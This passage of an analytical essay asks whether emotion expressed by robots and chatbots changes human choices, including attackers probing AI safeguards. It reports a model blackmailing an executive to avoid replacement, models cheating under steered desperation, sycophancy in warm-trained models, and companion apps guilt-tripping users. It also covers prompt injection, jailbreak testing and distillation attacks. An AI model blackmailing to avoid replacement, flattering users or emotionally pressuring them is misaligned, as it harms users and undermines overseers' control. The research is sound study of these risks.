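It is less clear that the emotion itself persuaded the other side. Removing the emotion labels also changed what the model learned, and a label may work as an instruction to try a different tactic. In the debt negotiations, choosing emotions at random scored 40.6 per cent, compared with 5.0 per cent for a large model with no emotional instructions. In the other three settings, random emotions did slightly worse than that model. The trained negotiator's score also fell to 13.3 per cent against a smaller opponent. Long and colleagues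 warn that their results are not evidence about how people would perceive the negotiator.

### Warm and dominant negotiators

Personality is more like a general mood than like an emotion chosen each turn. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) propose experiments that hold an AI negotiator's warmth and dominance at precise levels, which human negotiators find hard to do. The article reports no new experiments.

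Vaccaro, Curhan and others ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, then set the agents against each other in more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better on every main measure, and dominant ones were especially good at winning a larger share for themselves. Agents also benefited from tricks that have no equivalent between people, such as prompt injection, in which one agent slips instructions into its messages for the other to follow.

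Warmth was not assigned at random, however, so people who made their agents warm may also have written better instructions in other ways. The evidence on warmth in human negotiations is less consistent. Vaccaro and Curhan cite one study in which a warm tone led to worse prices when the two sides divided a fixed amount, and another in which displays of positive emotion helped close deals and gain concessions.

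They also say the evidence is mixed on whether people react to AI negotiators as they do to human ones. In one study they cite, groups of humans and groups of language models achieved similar total gains in a bargaining game, but the models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. This makes models poor substitutes for people, since an emotional display that works on an accommodating model might fail on a person who is used to refusing.

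### From bargaining to guarding

Expressed emotion has two advantages in bargaining that it lacks in the standard security game. Both sides can gain from an agreement, so each has something to lose if the other walks away. Each side also has a hidden limit on what it will accept, and the emotion it expresses can seem to reveal that limit.

Suppose a seller thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the buyer would pay 100 points and a 30 per cent chance that she would pay only 60. If he can make one offer and gets nothing if she refuses, asking for 100 is worth 70 points on average and asking for 60 is worth 60, so he asks for 100. Then she gets angry, and he now thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that she would pay 100. Asking for 100 is now worth 50 points on average, so this modest change in his belief leads him to cut his price by 40 per cent, to 60.

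The price effects in these experiments can't be used to estimate how often an attacker who knows the coverage would change gates. He has no hidden limit to estimate, and in a zero-sum game he and the defender can't both gain. The prisoner's dilemma results don't transfer to him either, because a friendly face worked there by suggesting that cooperation would be returned, and he and the defender have nothing to cooperate on.

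An attacker who doesn't know the coverage, or who fears retaliation, is in a position more like the seller's. The experiments suggest that people will use a machine's emotional display as a clue even though they know it is a machine. The effect may be small and may depend on the attacker's options. Vaccaro and Curhan cite Sinaceur and Tiedens, who found in 2006 that anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives. An attacker with another gate worth nearly as much has a good alternative, so he can go there instead of giving up.

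The finding that emotion expressed in text works about as well as a facial expression is more likely to carry over to security games, because it concerns how people interpret emotional displays rather than what they are bargaining over. If it does, a defender who communicates only in text would not be at much of a disadvantage.

Spite may also be weaker against a machine. De Melo and colleagues cite ultimatum game experiments in which people accepted unfair offers more readily from a computer than from a person, and sweated in response to unfair offers only when the offers came from a person. An attacker insulted by a robot may therefore be less willing to give up points to hurt the defender than the people who paid to punish an insulting human opponent. But if he thinks the robot's owner is insulting him, he may be just as willing.

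## Chatbots and robots that express feelings to their users

In the negotiation experiments, people earned points for their choices. In daily life, most people who meet an expressive machine are instead deciding whether to switch it off, end a conversation or repeat a request, and there is no table of payoffs for judging which choice would be a mistake. Studies of these situations therefore can't show whether a display of emotion makes people choose worse, but some do show whether it changes what people do.

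### A robot that asked to stay on

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The participants planned a week of activities with it and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. Nao said it was scared and begged about half of them not to, but stayed silent with the others.

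Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. The difference is 28 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Those who switched the robot off waited an average of 10.0 seconds after a plea and 4.7 seconds without one. These averages exclude the people who left the robot on, so they probably understate the plea's effect.

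Some of the people who left Nao on said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will. Others were surprised, curious about what it would do next, or worried about doing something wrong. The comparison with a silent robot does little to rule out these other reasons, because some people might also have left Nao on if it had calmly announced that it was still saving data.

The robot's general manner mattered less than the plea. Nao joked and talked about itself with half of the participants and was businesslike with the rest, but this did not significantly change how many left it on. People hesitated longest when the businesslike robot pleaded with them, at 14.4 seconds compared with 6.2 for the chatty one. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the plea clashed with the impression people had already formed.

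None of these people had anything against Nao, and they lost nothing by leaving it on. The plea didn't reliably delay people with strongly negative attitudes to robots, though disliking robots is very different from wanting to harm one. Horstmann and colleagues also describe a repeat of one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in which a robot, rather than a person, received the electric shocks. Every participant went up to the maximum voltage, compared with 40 per cent in the original, although many showed compassion for the robot. An attacker who expects a reward may be more like these participants than like Nao's, because he too has a reason to continue regardless of what he feels.

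### Companion apps that protest at a goodbye

AI companion apps offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, and many of them earn more the longer people stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. In each of 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then said it was leaving.

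Across five of the apps, 37 per cent of replies used guilt, neediness or some other emotional pressure, ranging from 14 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used any.

De Freitas and colleagues tested how such replies affect people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye when told to, and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people only read a farewell and its reply, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

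| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |

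All five forms of pressure kept people significantly longer than the neutral farewell. But the most effective reply expressed hardly any feeling. It hinted at something the user didn't yet know, and people stayed to find out what. The needy reply, the most openly emotional, added only 26 seconds and less than one message.

Guilt didn't explain any of these effects, but curiosity explained part of the effect of the hint. Anger explained some of the extra messages after every kind of pressure, but not the extra time, which is consistent with people sending quick, angry replies. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back. In 75 per cent of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Over half of those who answered the needy reply were polite, and about a fifth pushed back.

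The neutral farewell also closed the conversation, whereas the other replies invited an answer, so an unemotional question about the weather might have kept people for another half a minute too. The participants said goodbye because the experimenters told them to, so they may have been in less of a hurry than someone who wants to leave.

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The experiment did not test the needy reply, which might well have more effect on someone who has talked to the same companion for months.

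The last column of the table suggests that pressure can backfire later, just as negotiators who gave in to an angry opponent sometimes took revenge afterwards. The needy reply raised the intention to quit by 24 points, while the hint, which kept people longest, didn't raise it. However, De Freitas and colleagues measured only stated intentions about a fictional app, not actual quitting.

### Users who insult the machine

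A chatbot with a persistently bad mood is more like the moody defender in the security game than a chatbot that reacts to a single goodbye is. *The Dynamics of Emotional Chats with Bots* (2014) describes an experiment in which such a chatbot's mood affected people's language more than their conduct. People who talked to its negative version used more angry words and fewer positive ones than people who talked to its positive version, and they agreed with it less often. But they did not retaliate or try to dominate it, and its mood made no difference to how quickly they replied or how much they wrote.

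Many users insult chatbots, and researchers have asked how a chatbot should respond. Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, collected existing systems' replies to abuse and had online workers rate how appropriate they were. Polite refusals scored well with everyone. Ratings of some other replies depended on the rater's age and the severity of the abuse. The raters were bystanders, though, and a reply they find appropriate may do nothing to stop the user's insults.

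*Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) describes an experiment to find out which replies stop users from abusing a chatbot built for open-ended conversation. Its developers sorted the 500 most common offensive remarks, which made up 53 per cent of those collected, into types such as insults, criticism and sexual comments. When a user made an offensive remark, the chatbot might ask why he had said it, object to it, or respond with empathy. The developers wrote the objections and empathetic replies by hand to suit each type of offence.

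With each of these replies, the chatbot also changed the topic, for instance by asking about the user's favourite musician. If the abuse then stopped, the change of topic could have been the reason, whatever the tone of the reply.

Someone who swears at a chatbot is hostile but usually isn't trying to get anything the chatbot is guarding. He may want a reaction, or just to let off steam, and a reply that bores or shames him might be enough to make him stop. But a person who wants instructions for breaking into a neighbour's email account still wants them after a reply that shames him.

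### The tone of a refusal

A chatbot is most like the defender in a security game when it refuses a request. The user can then give up, rephrase the request or take it elsewhere, and the tone of the refusal might influence that choice.

Most of the research measures how people feel about refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarises earlier work by Wester and colleagues, who found that people considered brief refusals more frustrating and less useful than ones that gave information or suggested an alternative. In a larger study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 Americans rated a total of 3,840 responses to requests.

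Each participant read a request and the reason for it, which was either innocent or malicious. Someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people. The participant then saw a response that complied in full, refused flatly, refused with an explanation, offered a related topic, or gave general information without usable detail. Flat refusals got the worst ratings. Giving general information reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal, and participants liked it best of the refusals whatever the reason for the request.

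This doesn't show that a gentler tone helps, because the responses also differed in content. People may have preferred general information because they got something from it, or because it contained no open refusal. Zheng and colleagues describe this kind of response as creating "an illusion of compliance".

The study also provides little evidence about hostile users. People told to imagine a malicious motive reacted worse to being refused than those told to imagine an innocent one, but Zheng and colleagues could not check whether anyone stayed in character. Participants rated how willing they would be to use the chatbot again but made no further requests.

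A blunt tone may provoke some people into doing the opposite of what a chatbot advises. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) compared three styles of chatbot feedback, and many participants said they would ignore the bluntest chatbot or become more determined to do what they had planned. One participant felt that the chatbot thought they were an idiot. The participants were predicting their own behaviour, and such predictions are often wrong.

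No published experiment seems to have changed only the tone of a refusal and recorded what people with harmful aims do next. A harmless version would not be difficult to run. Researchers could pay people to try to extract a password from a chatbot, have it refuse in the same words with a friendly, neutral or angry sentence added, and count how many attempts each person makes before giving up.

### Models trained to be warm

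In the security game, the defender can express a different mood without changing the coverage. A language model's tone is harder to separate from the rest of its behavior, because the same network produces both the tone and the answer.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound warmer. They rewrote the chatbots' replies in 1,617 real conversations to be friendlier, while trying to keep the content the same, and trained the models on the rewritten conversations. They then tested the original and warm models on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

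The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the gap was about 11 points, and the warm models often erred by agreeing with the user. This tendency to tell people what they want to hear is called sycophancy.

Training itself doesn't seem to explain the warm models' higher error rates. Three of the models were also trained the same way on replies rewritten in a cold style, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models' answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only to 7.0 points.

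Another of their tests is more relevant to guarding. On a standard set of harmful requests, the warm models refused about as often as the originals. An attacker who took a friendly tone as a sign that a model would give in to a harmful request would have been wrong about these models. He might have had more success getting them to accept a false claim, because warmth made them worse at contradicting people.

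Ibrahim and colleagues measured the models' answers but not what people did with them, so the study doesn't show whether users trust a warm model's mistakes more than a cold one's.

### Whether the tone reflects anything inside the model

A chatbot's tone matters to an attacker if it helps him predict what the chatbot will do. Anger could help him do this if it had the same cause as the chatbot's refusals.

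Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives some idea of how closely the emotion in a model's text is connected to its internal activity. The researchers had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions and recorded the patterns of internal activity that went with each one. They could then measure these patterns in other conversations, or artificially strengthen and weaken them. They found that a pattern linked to desperation could increase cheating without showing in the text.

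The patterns strongly affect behaviour. In one test, the model plays an office assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Slightly strengthening the pattern for desperation raised the figure to 72 per cent, while strengthening the pattern for calm by the same amount lowered it to zero. Moderate anger also made blackmail more common. Extreme anger made it less common, because the model told the whole company about the affair and so had nothing left to threaten him with.

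In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) did something similar with a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They adjusted the pleasantness, intensity and sense of control in its internal emotional state. This changed its reasoning, its safety and its behaviour on multi-step tasks, and again, strengthening an emotion did not always strengthen its effect.

Anger is the emotion that matters most to someone facing a refusal, and Anthropic found the anger pattern in some of the model's refusals. When a user asked for ways to keep young, low-income gamblers playing, the pattern was active throughout the model's private reasoning about the harm this would do. It was somewhat weaker in the refusal the user saw, so a user who judged by the reply alone would have underestimated it.

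Anthropic also measured how well the patterns just before a reply predicted those during the reply, and found a correlation of 0.87. This shows that the model prepares an emotional tone before it starts to write. It doesn't show that a reader could infer the model's internal state from its tone, because both measurements come from inside the model. The result also covers only the openings of replies to eight prompts.

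A lasting mood is even harder to infer. The patterns mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the same patterns respond to the emotions of users and story characters. The researchers looked for a separate pattern that would track a speaker's mood over time, even when it was hidden, but what they found did not work on ordinary text. A chatbot that sounds gloomy for an hour may be producing that tone anew in each reply, based on what it has already written. The researchers do not rule out a lasting state that their methods missed.

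Others doubt that these patterns belong to the model. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent fear while attributing it to the user or to a fictional character. It argues that evidence that the model has its own emotion would have to follow the system's own history, not just what human writing says about emotions. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) accepts that the patterns influence output, but objects that they don't reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions as emotions do in animals. These objections matter less to an attacker, who could use any pattern that made refusals more likely and showed in the model's tone.

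Training can further weaken the connection between how a model sounds and what it does. Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after it was trained to be an assistant, and found that the training made gloomy and reflective patterns more active, and playful or spiteful ones less active. The researchers warn that penalising a model for displaying negative emotions may only teach it to hide them. If a developer trained away every sign of anger, the model might sound equally calm whether or not it was about to do something drastic.

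### Who sets the tone

The company that deploys a chatbot (the operator) can also choose its tone directly by writing a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Sun and colleagues mention "You are happy today" as an example of an instruction that sets a model's emotion. Anger between people is more believable because calm people find it hard to imitate, but an operator can make a chatbot express anger by adding one sentence to the system prompt.

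Such an instruction can affect a chatbot's accuracy as well as its style. In the 2025 version of their study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim and colleagues told two of the models to be warm. When users suggested wrong answers, this instruction raised error rates by up to 14 percentage points in one model and 12 in the other, though the effects were smaller and less consistent than those of training. A warm tone may therefore be a reason to check a chatbot's facts, even when the operator asked for that tone.

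A chatbot's expressed mood is a much poorer guide to what the chatbot has detected. Suppose a user keeps rephrasing a request to extract something harmful, and in 20 of every 100 such conversations the model has detected his aim and will refuse every version. Left to itself, the model sounds stern in 12 of those 20 conversations and in 8 of the other 80. A stern reply then means a 60 per cent chance that further rephrasing will fail.

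Now suppose that half of all operators tell their chatbots to sound stern all the time. If he has 100 conversations with each kind of chatbot, he hears a stern reply in 120 of the 200, and the model has identified his aim in 32 of those 120. The chance that a stern reply means the model has identified his aim falls to 27 per cent, not much above the 20 per cent he would have assumed without hearing any tone.

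He can recover some of the lost information by asking a few harmless questions first. If the chatbot is stern in answering those too, its sternness means nothing, but a change from friendly to stern when he makes his request is more informative. An operator can anticipate this too, by telling the chatbot to turn stern whenever certain subjects come up, whether or not it would keep refusing. The user can also remove whatever warning the chatbot's tone might have given him by telling it to be cheerful, if it obeys.

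## Where an AI deployment differs from the security game

Several researchers have applied the security game, or similar models, to protecting AI systems. Some of the game's assumptions fit this setting well, but others fail in ways that change the effect a defender's mood could have.

### Stackelberg models of AI security

Kim and colleagues propose using security games to decide what to check when checking is limited. Companies train chatbots on the preferences of paid annotators, and someone who wants to corrupt a model can become an annotator and give misleading answers. According to earlier work they cite, corrupting 1 to 5 per cent of the preferences can meaningfully change what a model produces. The company can't recheck every answer, so it would commit to a random auditing plan, just as the defender commits to her coverage. It could plan tests of a new model the same way. Coding errors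 may be more common than medical ones, for example, but medical errors can do far more harm, so reviewers should consider harm as well as frequency. A company with several models could also use the method to decide which model should handle each task.

Kim and colleagues concede that expecting attackers to see the whole auditing plan is unrealistic. They defend the assumption as cautious, since a plan that works when part of it leaks will probably also work when less of it leaks. They also expect payoffs to be hard to estimate, because the damage from a corrupted answer depends on how it affects the trained model and the ways models fail keep changing.

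Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, model a developer who can pay to find weaknesses before attackers do, and to repair them faster after an attack. The attacker sees what she has invested and then decides how hard to search. If he puts in effort a, and each unit of effort finds a weakness at rate r, he gets there before her with probability ra/(ra + m), where m is the rate at which she finds weaknesses. He can then use the weakness for an average time of 1/μ, where μ is her repair rate. If that is worth v per unit of time and each unit of effort costs him k, his expected payoff is

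(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ka

His best response is not to search at all when

mμ ≥ vr/k

In the numerical example, v is 4 and r and k are both 1, so the developer has to raise mμ to 4. When m and μ are both 1, the attacker searches and succeeds half the time. The developer loses 8 per unit of time while the attacker is inside, for an expected loss of 4.

Suppose that raising m by one unit costs the defender 1.5 and raising μ by one unit costs her 2. She could then deter the attacker completely at a cost of about 3.43, but she does better to spend about 1.40 and accept a one-in-three chance of a break-in, which brings her total expected cost to 3.03.

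Better testing can also make an attacker search harder, because he has to get there first. If each unit of effort reduced his payoff by only 0.25, raising m from 1 to 4 would raise his best effort from 3 to 4, but his chance of success would still fall from 75 to 50 per cent. An experimenter who measured only attackers' effort could therefore mistake a good defence for a bad one, including in an experiment on tone.

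Expressed mood plays no part in either paper. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, it could matter only by changing what the attacker believes about m and μ, what a weakness is worth to him, or how costly his effort feels. If the developer in the example invested nothing, the attacker's effort would have to feel four times as costly before he gave up.

### Who makes the commitment

In the security game, the defender who expresses anger also set the coverage. With a chatbot, the company trains the model, builds the filters and decides whom to ban, while the model writes the replies. If a chatbot sounds furious and hints at consequences, the attacker has to judge whether anyone able to impose them backs the threat.

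Anthropic has given its models one way to act on such a display. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), Claude Opus 4 showed "apparent distress" when users sought harmful material, and the company now lets the model end a conversation as a last resort. The model can therefore carry out its threat, but the threat is very small because the user can immediately start a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

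In their policies, companies threaten more than this, but they don't make a commitment in the game's sense. Anthropic (2026) writes on its Transparency Hub that it "may" warn, suspend or cut off users who break its rules. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* quotes a clause in which Anthropic also reserves the right to "block or modify model outputs". An attacker who reads these policies learns that there are penalties, but not how likely he is to face one.

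Safeguards can also change after an attacker has studied them. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), testers at Britain's AI Security Institute got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. They share such findings with the companies, which then try to fix the problems. An attacker who worked out last week what a chatbot would refuse may therefore face different safeguards today, without any announcement of the change.

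Commitment does hold when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because the developer can't take back copies that people have already downloaded. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) models this case as a Stackelberg game in which the attacker inspects the published model before choosing an attack. He weighs his chance of success against the resources the attack takes and any damage it does to the model's usefulness. This is much closer to the original game, because the defence is fixed and the attacker can examine it. But he alters the model instead of arguing with it, so its tone is even less likely to affect him.

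### Learning by trying

In the standard game, the attacker knows the coverage at every gate before he moves. Someone who wants harmful help from a chatbot usually has to ask to find out whether it will refuse. Han and Zhu (2025) model this in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*. The defender commits only to her latest reply, and the attacker reads it before deciding what to send next. He gets 1 point if he eventually succeeds and nothing otherwise, so a refusal never makes him worse off.

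The defender in this model can accept a request, reject it, or redirect the conversation to something safer. Redirecting avoids the immediate harm but keeps the conversation going, which may give the attacker another chance. Rejecting is safer, but Zheng and colleagues found that ordinary users dislike flat refusals.

According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time its testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, though every system they tested was still vulnerable. A longer search gives irritation and boredom more time to affect an attacker. It also gives him more results to learn from, so he should gradually stop relying on a tone that doesn't predict those results.

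An attacker can't see the safeguards directly, so a defender may be able to mislead him about them. In the model of *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026), the defender gives the attacker a false picture of where she is weakest, and he directs his attack there. As the defender becomes more capable, the attacker's gain disappears. This method changes only the attacker's beliefs, which confirms that they are worth influencing. However, it gives him false information about particular weaknesses, which a general mood can't do.

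The number of targets isn't fixed either. Majumdar and Chavan show that continued testing will eventually close every weakness in a finite set, provided each one always has some chance of discovery and repairs work and last. With 1,000 weaknesses and a 1 per cent chance of finding each one per round, the developer needs at most about 990 rounds to be 95 per cent sure they are all closed. But if longer conversations keep creating new weaknesses, she may eventually close each one and still have others open at any given moment. An attacker who knows this has good reason to think some weakness is open, however confident the chatbot sounds.

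### What a refusal costs, and who hears it

A burglar who picks the wrong gate may go to prison, but a person who gets a refusal from a chatbot has often lost only a minute. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that attackers who meet a refusal will probably try several other models. One defender owns all the gates in the three-gate example, so she has no reason to drive an attacker from a strong gate to a weak one. A company whose chatbot drives an attacker to a competitor's weaker model protects itself but may not prevent any harm.

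The standard game also has no innocent visitors. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, and a hostile tone makes a tenth of attackers give up, the chatbot will be rude to about 10,000 ordinary people for every attacker who leaves. To justify the hostile tone, the harm prevented each time an attacker leaves would have to be about 10,000 times as bad as the unpleasantness to each ordinary user, even without counting the customers the company would lose.

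The company could spare most users by reserving the hostile tone for suspicious conversations, but an attacker could then use the tone to work out what the system had noticed. He might change his approach or switch accounts before the company had enough evidence to ban him. A system that stayed equally polite to everyone would give him less information.

### When it is worth trying again

Suppose an attacker believes that each attempt has a probability p of success. Success is worth R to him, and each attempt costs him c in time, effort and money. If he can try as often as he likes, he goes on while

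pR > c

With p = 0.01, R = 100 and c = 0.5, each attempt wins him 1 point on average and uses half a point, so he keeps trying. On average, he needs 100 attempts, which use 50 points, and he finishes 50 points ahead.

The chatbot's mood can stop him only if it changes his estimate of p, c or R. The table shows how much each estimate would have to change to stop him if the other two stayed the same.

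| What the mood changes | Present value | Value at which he is indifferent | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of success, p | 0.01 | 0.005 | Halve it |
| Felt cost of an attempt, c | 0.5 | 1 | Double it |
| Value of success, R | 100 | 50 | Halve it |

These are large changes for a tone of voice to produce. Smaller changes can add up, but even if p and R each fell by 20 per cent and c rose by 20 per cent, that would not quite be enough to deter him. He would expect to gain 0.64 points from an attempt, slightly more than the 0.6 points he would feel he was giving up to make it.

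A change in mood could also move these numbers in the wrong direction. In Yip and colleagues' slider experiments, people worked harder after an opponent insulted them. Repeating a request is probably more like moving sliders than comparing gates, so an insult could make the attacker want to win and make another attempt feel like less effort.

Some people also enjoy getting a reaction. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) reports interviews with 28 people who try to make language models misbehave and say they mean no harm. Many gave curiosity or play as a major motive, and one liked the phrase "trying to provoke language models". If an angry reply is worth more than half a point to such a person, he will keep going even if he has no chance of getting what he asked for. A dull refusal removes that reward, which is an argument against making a chatbot express anger.

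The calculation so far assumes that p never changes, but an attacker should lower his estimate of p after each failure. Suppose he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the system has a weakness he could find. If it does, each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, and if it doesn't, every attempt will fail. His first attempt then has a 1 per cent chance of success, as before. After n failures, the odds that the weakness exists have fallen from 1 to 0.98ⁿ. He should stop once he puts the chance that it exists below 25 per cent, which takes 55 failures.

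If the chatbot sounds so sure of itself that the attacker initially puts the chance of a weakness at 40 per cent instead of 50, he will still try, but he will stop after 35 failures. If the weakness does exist, his chance of finding it before he gives up falls from 67 to 51 per cent. Expressed mood could therefore protect a system a little without stopping anyone at the first refusal. This works only if he believes that confident chatbots are safer than others, and he has reason to doubt that if operators can make any chatbot sound confident.

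Dividing the stopping rule by p gives R > c/p, where c/p is the average total cost of a success. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports a rough real-world counterpart, FAR.AI's estimates of what an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards in high-risk areas. They ranged from $58 for the weakest of four leading models to over $14,000 for the two strongest. An attacker willing to spend $1,000 would be wasting his money on the strongest two, however friendly they sounded. He would give up on the weakest only if attempts felt 17 times as expensive as they are. So mood could make a difference only if the real cost of getting past a model's safeguards were close to what the attacker was willing to pay. He can also rely less on tone when such tests are published, because he can look up how strong the safeguards are.

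### Attackers that are programs

Many attackers never read the chatbot's replies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities. The accounts exchanged over 16 million messages with Claude, far too many for anyone to read for tone. When Anthropic released a new model during one of these campaigns, the laboratory responsible redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. These attackers responded to a change in what they could get, and a sterner tone would probably have made no difference to them.

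A simple program stops when it meets a stopping condition in its instructions. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026), which proposes fighting automated scams by making their conversations expensive, notes that a scammer could add cost controls that end unproductive conversations. Such a control is a version of the retry rule written into software. The defender can trigger it by raising the cost of each exchange, but not by making the exchange unpleasant.

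If the attacking program is a language model, the defender's tone might still matter. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) describes games in which language models play both sides and exchange written messages, and says that full rationality and complete knowledge of the payoffs may be poor assumptions in such games. Luca and colleagues had language models haggle with each other and found that emotional instructions changed the results, so an attacking model might also respond to a defender's anger. But its response would depend on its training and its owner's instructions. An effect measured in people, such as Pepper's effect on its players, does not predict the size or even the direction of the model's response.

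### Bans and audits

Account bans bring back the penalty that a simple refusal lacks. Suppose each attempt has a probability b of getting the attacker banned, and a ban costs him B. If he can always open another account, he goes on while

pR > c + bB

In the example, he gains half a point per attempt before allowing for bans. If b is 2 per cent, he stops only if he would lose more than 25 points from a ban. If B is 10, the risk of a ban reduces his gain by only 0.2 points per attempt, so he carries on.

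B can be tiny for organised attackers. *Identity Amortization* (2026) estimates from older published prices that a phone-verified account costs about 15 US cents. The same prices imply 3 to 9 cents per account if one SIM card can verify five. If a point is treated as a dollar, a 2 per cent risk of losing a 15-cent account adds 0.3 cents to the expected cost of an attempt. Anthropic describes networks that replace each account the company bans, including one that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

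Individuals can also return after a ban. According to AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026), OpenAI found the second account only after police had named the shooter.

Bans work better when accounts are hard to replace. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) suggests stricter checks on identity or payment for this reason, and Anthropic has tightened verification for the kinds of account that attackers most often exploited. A ban also harms someone more if they have years of work in their account or depend on it for their job.

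But the penalty can fall on the wrong people. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and received 398,000 appeals. It reversed 42,000 bans, or one for every nine or ten appeals. These figures don't show how many of the other bans were mistaken, because most people who lose an account don't appeal.

Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations among the grounds for a ban, so a chatbot could truthfully tell a user that further attempts put his account at risk. If he would lose 10 points from a ban, and the warning raised his estimate of b, the chance of a ban per attempt, from 2 to 6 per cent, his expected loss would be 0.6 points per attempt and he would stop. A calm warning can have this effect, but anger could have it only if he thought bans were more likely after angry replies.

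Of all the proposed uses, auditing human annotators fits the security game best. Reviewers are scarce, the company can set its auditing rate in advance, and annotators have pay to lose. Suppose a corrupted answer is worth R to a dishonest annotator if nobody checks it and costs him P if someone does. Honest work gives him neither. The company deters him if it checks at least a share

x = R/(R + P)

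of the answers. If P is nine times R, checking 10 per cent is enough. If P equals R, the company has to check half.

An annotator who knows roughly how often his employer checks his work is in much the same position as Roth and colleagues' players. A stern or friendly message from the auditor would leave the auditing rate and the penalty unchanged. But those players had to attack, while the annotator can choose to work honestly, so the message might also affect whether he cheats at all. Anyone repeating the robot experiment in a real AI setting would do better to start with the auditor's messages to annotators than with a chatbot's refusals.
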